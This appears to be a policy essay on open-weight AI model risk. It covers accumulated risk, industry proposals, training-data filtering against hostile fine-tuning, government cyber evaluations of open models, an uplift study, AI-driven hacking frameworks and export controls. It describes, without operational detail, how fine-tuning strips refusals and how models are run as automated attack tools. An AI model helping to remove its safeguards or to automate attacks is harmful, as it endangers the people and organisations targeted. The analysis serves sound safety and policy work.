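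An absolute limit on risk would address accumulation directly, but it is hard to apply. NTIA considered even marginal risk extremely difficult to quantify, and an absolute limit requires an estimate of total risk. The limit may also seem unfair, since the developer whose model crosses it might add no more risk than each of the thirteen before it. Developers who expected a limit might also hurry to release their models first. A simpler safeguard is to compare the risk after each release with the risk on a fixed date, as well as with the risk the day before. The fourteenth model would still add only 5% to the previous day's risk, but the risk would have almost doubled since the fixed date.

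### A comparison that goes out of date

Besides the problem of accumulation across many releases, permanence complicates the assessment of a single release. Assessors compare a model with the alternatives available at the time, but its copies last much longer than those alternatives.

If an open-weight model and a closed one give equally good advice on making a poison, the open model seems to add no marginal risk on the day of release. But if the closed model's host discovers the problem three months later and blocks such requests, the open model then adds a great deal of risk, though nobody has altered it. A fair comparison would have included the host's ability to block requests after release.

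The case for release is also stronger if another developer would soon have published a similar model anyway. Suppose that misuse of an open model causes two extra units of harm a month, and that an equally capable model would have been published eight months later. The first release then adds 16 units of harm in total, because after eight months people could have done the same damage with the second model. This is probably the best answer that defenders of openness have to the argument from irreversibility. But it depends on the second release going ahead regardless of the first, which is not inevitable if each developer justifies publishing by pointing to the other.

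The method of Kapoor and colleagues allows an assessor to consider all this. In the fifth step, the assessor considers how defences will develop, and in the sixth, states assumptions about future technology. But these are forecasts, and they can become outdated. The low rating for automated searches for security flaws was based on the assumption that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved. By July 2026, even the companies that wrote to defend open weights took it for granted that attackers were increasingly using advanced AI. The 2024 rating may still be right for the models of 2024, but applying it to a newer model requires a new assessment.

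Kapoor and colleagues also concede that their method cannot account for unforeseen dangers or weigh risks against benefits. The first gap matters more for open weights than for closed ones because a developer can withdraw a closed model, and none of the six steps includes the value of that option. An assessor who uses the test for a permanent release therefore has to estimate the added risk over the model's whole useful life and leave a margin for surprises.

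### What defenders of openness ask for

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for makers of business software, has put forward some of the most specific requests. BSA's *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (2026), which it published in August, asks the US government to:

- issue guidance on checking where an open model comes from and whether anyone has tampered with it
- let federal agencies buy products built on open models
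- treat open models as tools for cyber defence, and pay for shared testing tools and data
- base legal responsibility on how an organisation uses a model and not on how the developer released it

In early December, BSA was still pressing lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

Most of this is compatible with a cautious policy, and guidance on tampering would help with the long supply chains that worry advocates of restraint. The request about responsibility is more contentious. It suits a bank or a software company, which regulators can identify and fine, but it helps much less against an anonymous criminal. It would also relieve the developer of responsibility for releasing the weights, the one decision that nobody can reverse.

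Other defenders focus more on competition from China. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* compares proposals to restrict Chinese models to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices at home while Chinese carmakers gained ground abroad. It argues that people will adopt the best models wherever they are made, so the United States should build better ones.

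The leading American labs want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, by Gupta, Fuller and Speer (Manhattan Institute, October 2026), proposes granting this protection in exchange for a commitment to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

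This proposal is closer to the case for restraint than the usual argument for openness is, because it requires a check before the irreversible step of releasing the weights. If the labs published older models, they could also draw on months of experience with hosted versions. But the incentives need care, because the labs are reluctant to open even their old models, partly for fear of distillation. Some might not mind failing the evaluation if they could keep the antitrust protection anyway. A fixed schedule, meanwhile, puts pressure on evaluators to approve a model because its release date has arrived.

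## What the evidence shows on safeguards, added harm and rival models

A check before release, such as the evaluation in the Manhattan Institute's proposal, is worth more if the safeguards that pass it keep working after release. Its value also depends on how much harm the model could do without those safeguards, and on whether a rival is about to publish an equivalent model anyway. The evidence on these points is uneven.

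### Which safeguards last

Fine-tuning can undo a model's trained refusals and restore dangerous knowledge that its developer tried to remove after training. Some researchers have therefore tried to keep models from learning that knowledge in the first place.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which collaborated on the study, says in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that filtering could be more than ten times as effective at resisting such attacks as defences added after training, without a significant loss of performance.

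A model that refuses to answer a question may still have the answer in its weights, so an attacker only needs to change its behaviour. If the answer was filtered out of the training data, the model never learned it, and the attacker has to train the model on that information.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it in a prompt or through a search tool. They were far smaller than today's leading open-weight models, and nobody can be sure of catching every harmful passage in a much larger dataset. In the November 2025 update to the 2025 Report, Bengio writes that filtering may work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text.

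Cyberattacks are a harder case because the knowledge they require overlaps so much with ordinary programming. A developer that filtered out this knowledge thoroughly would end up with a worse coding model. Filtering, the longest-lasting safeguard, is therefore least useful against cyberattacks, one of the main kinds of misuse.

It is hard to tell how widely developers filter their training data. AISI noted in 2025 that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had reported looking into filtering but had not published their current methods or results. The *Singapore Consensus* on research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, July 2026) still rated curating and filtering training data as the safeguard hardest to remove after release. It listed reliable unlearning, the removal of knowledge from a finished model, as a problem for future research.

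Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI used malicious fine-tuning to measure what an attacker might gain by defeating the safeguards. According to Zhang, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, which were already public, did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI accepted that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models.

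This is a good way to test a model before an irreversible release, but it finds only the worst case that OpenAI's own staff could produce in 2025. Other people can keep trying for as long as copies exist, using methods invented later. A written test also measures how well a model answers questions about laboratory work, which may differ a lot from what a person can do in a laboratory with the model's help.

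With some newer models, attackers have little to remove. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its 2026 cyber tests of two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task. Moonshot's Kimi K3 attempted everything from writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw, to attacking a simulated network, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). (CAISI is the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.)

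### How much harm open weights have added

The clearest harm is still child sexual abuse imagery. Bengio reports that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making it with AI. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such imagery and has it taken down, confirmed 245 reports containing AI-generated images in 2024, up from 51 in 2023. These figures are a poor measure of the total, because one report can cover many images and the charity may have become better at finding them. They also don't separate open models from closed ones. But the link to open weights is documented, and it is plausible because a model on a private computer has no host to block such requests.

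In biology, the best evidence comes from an uplift study, an experiment that compares how well people do a potentially harmful task with and without AI. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models or only the internet. The tasks resembled the steps needed to produce a virus. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) and about five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core set of tasks.

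So few people finished that the study could easily have missed a real effect. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though not by a statistically significant margin. A pooled estimate put the AI group's success rate on a typical task at 1.4 times the internet group's, with an uncertainty range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. A dramatic effect on novices in mid-2025 is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible. The study is weaker evidence about trained biologists or later models. It also measured how much AI helps people who already have the internet, so it doesn't show how much open weights add when closed models are already available.

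These findings are compatible. An abusive image does harm as soon as somebody makes and shares it, and an image generator from 2022 could already produce one. A biological weapon requires physical skills that a model can describe but not supply. Abusive images have spread and no biological catastrophe has occurred, but neither fact is therefore a reliable guide to the other danger.

Cyberattacks fall somewhere between the two, because a model can carry out much of the work itself. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in late September 2026 software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but observers had not yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November, however, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked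 rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

The NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to hacking frameworks, which let a model plan and run an attack, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to hosted models. It gave no figures for how many attacks used open models or resellers.

The most prominent framework, Artex, can turn any large language model into a hacking tool, according to Greig (2026) in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, so finding it in an attack does not reveal which kind of model was used. Attackers using Artex took personal information about some 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, according to the FBI alert reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026). Officials have also tied it to breaches of CIA and FBI systems by China-linked hackers, Constantin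 (2026) reports in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*. Artex is open-source, and although its developer deleted it from GitHub in October, copies and modified versions continue to spread, much as model weights do.

Even a precise count of the attacks carried out with open models would overstate how many attacks those models added. In a hypothetical case, attackers use open models for 60 of every 100 attacks and resold access to closed models for the other 40. If two-thirds of those 60 attacks would otherwise have been carried out with resold access, open weights would account for 20 extra attacks, not 60. Attackers can also switch in the other direction. The company hosting a closed model can find and close resellers' accounts, but this achieves less if the resellers' customers can move to an open model that nobody can shut off.

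There is direct evidence that open models can do offensive cyber work at low cost. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working exploits before the fixes had reached users, at roughly $1,000 per release. In the tests described in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, long simulated attacks cost about $85 per run with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker V4-Pro. These price differences matter to criminals who attack thousands of targets.

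The NCSC also said that the attacks it had seen exploited no new kinds of weakness, that the frameworks were easy to detect, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. Defenders use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during an incident involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The autumn's attacks fit Papadatos' view better, at least for organisations that are slow to install fixes.

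### How long the lag is

The 2026 Report put open-weight models six months to a year behind the best closed ones. Zhang notes that this matches an earlier estimate by the research group Epoch AI. More recent measurements are mostly under a year too, but they vary with the subject and the test. CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) found a lag about twice as long as the one Epoch AI published that month.

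| Published | Source | Capability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | General, for DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General, average since January | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber | 4 to 7 months (6 to 10 through most of 2025) |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber, for GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI estimated the lag by giving each model five attempts at 70 short cyber tasks and finding an earlier closed model with a similar score. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched Opus 4.6, from February, a lag of four months. On longer simulated attacks it only matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a lag of nearly seven months. AISI did not tune the open models for the tests and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Epoch AI's October figure is the newest, but the two organisations used different tests, so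 it doesn't show that the lag has grown since July.

*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks but only 4 to 6 on public ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, which probably explains part of the difference.

Kimi K3 shows how far apart two assessments of the same model can be. In July it beat the best American models in a ranking of front-end coding, as reported in Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that the gap with the United States had shrunk to a matter of weeks, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. A week after the model appeared, UK AISI and CAISI published cyber results that looked very different:

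| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Exploits that gave full control, out of 41 attempts | – | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 did complete the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so this shows a danger to small, poorly protected organisations more than to well-defended ones. On these results, Fedasiuk's figure of "weeks" may apply to coding, but not to the most dangerous cyber skills.

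The lag gives defenders time to prepare. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were among the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. Defenders with access to such models could look for flaws and repair them before attackers had equally capable models without safeguards. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio and colleagues) reports that new models have raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%.

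However, finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the repair, and the Firefox experiment shows that a published repair can help an attacker. Past lags are also an uncertain guide to future ones. If open models took six or seven months to match the April models, they would have done so in October or November 2026, but AISI warned that its results could not predict whether open models would reproduce those jumps. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after two models solved AISI's hardest simulated attack, as reported in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). With a similar lag, defenders might have until about the middle of 2027 before open models can do the same, but that estimate is equally uncertain.

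A shorter lag between closed and open models helps the case for openness in one respect, because attackers who can already use a slightly better closed model, for instance through a reseller, gain less from an open one. But it also weakens the early warning that NTIA relied on. If a government needs six months to test a closed model and act, and open models catch up in four, it will act too late.

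Advocates of restraint can argue that a short lag makes decisions before release more urgent. But a short lag also reduces the expected benefit of keeping a capability closed, since a similar one may soon be public anyway. It therefore matters whether developers would publish regardless of what others do.

### What one developer or country can hold back

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, citing a possible way around their cyber safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Lawfare describes the order as the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of to chips. The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and advertised that anyone could run it anywhere.

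Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 well before the order, so the timing doesn't show that American restraint caused the release, but it does show that restraint in one country need not delay a release in another. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but still significantly weaker than the best closed American models. In late June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States and the UK, warned that AI was making cyber threats faster and more sophisticated. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) says the agencies believe that nobody can confine powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users any longer. The Kimi K3 results suggest that this belief was premature, because in July keeping the best models closed still kept some abilities out of open-weight models.

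Restraint by Z.ai alone would have achieved less. If it had withheld GLM-5.2, the next open model with better cyber skills would have been Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot planned to publish on 27 July. Z.ai could therefore have delayed that level of capability by about six weeks, assuming that Moonshot kept to its plan and no other developer released a comparable model sooner. Several leading Chinese developers acting together could have delayed it for longer. If an American developer had withheld a weaker open model, the maximum capability available would not have changed, though withholding it could still matter if that model were safer or easier to run.

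Governments have limited control over weights that are already public. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department wrote a rule to control exports of the most advanced models' weights, but it exempted published weights. *The open weight paradox* quotes the department's explanation that the benefits of allowing publication without a licence "currently outweigh the risks". Under the rule, a developer would have needed a licence to send unpublished weights to some foreign customers, but not to publish them. The department announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule. Even without the exemption, the rule could not have stopped a Chinese company from publishing its own model in China.

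The hosted models in the June order were easier to control because Anthropic could switch them off. However, according to the Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's question.

Closed developers may have some indirect influence over what open models can do. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, which means training on another model's answers, may partly explain Kimi K3's weakness in cyber tasks. If so, a closed developer whose model refuses to give dangerous answers also keeps competitors from training on them. However, a competitor with enough computing power can train the missing skills directly.

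A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Such data centres had let Chinese developers use Nvidia chips abroad without importing them. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

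A delay of that size would give defenders much more time if other developers also slowed down. It would also delay useful models along with dangerous ones, and it would not affect GLM-5.3 or any other model whose weights people already have. Just Security argues that export controls may provide time but cannot determine who leads in AI when open releases spread innovation around the world. Extra time may be enough for preparing against cyberattacks. Epoch AI took the most recent measurement of the lag a month before the rule came into force, so it is too early to tell how much time the rule will provide.
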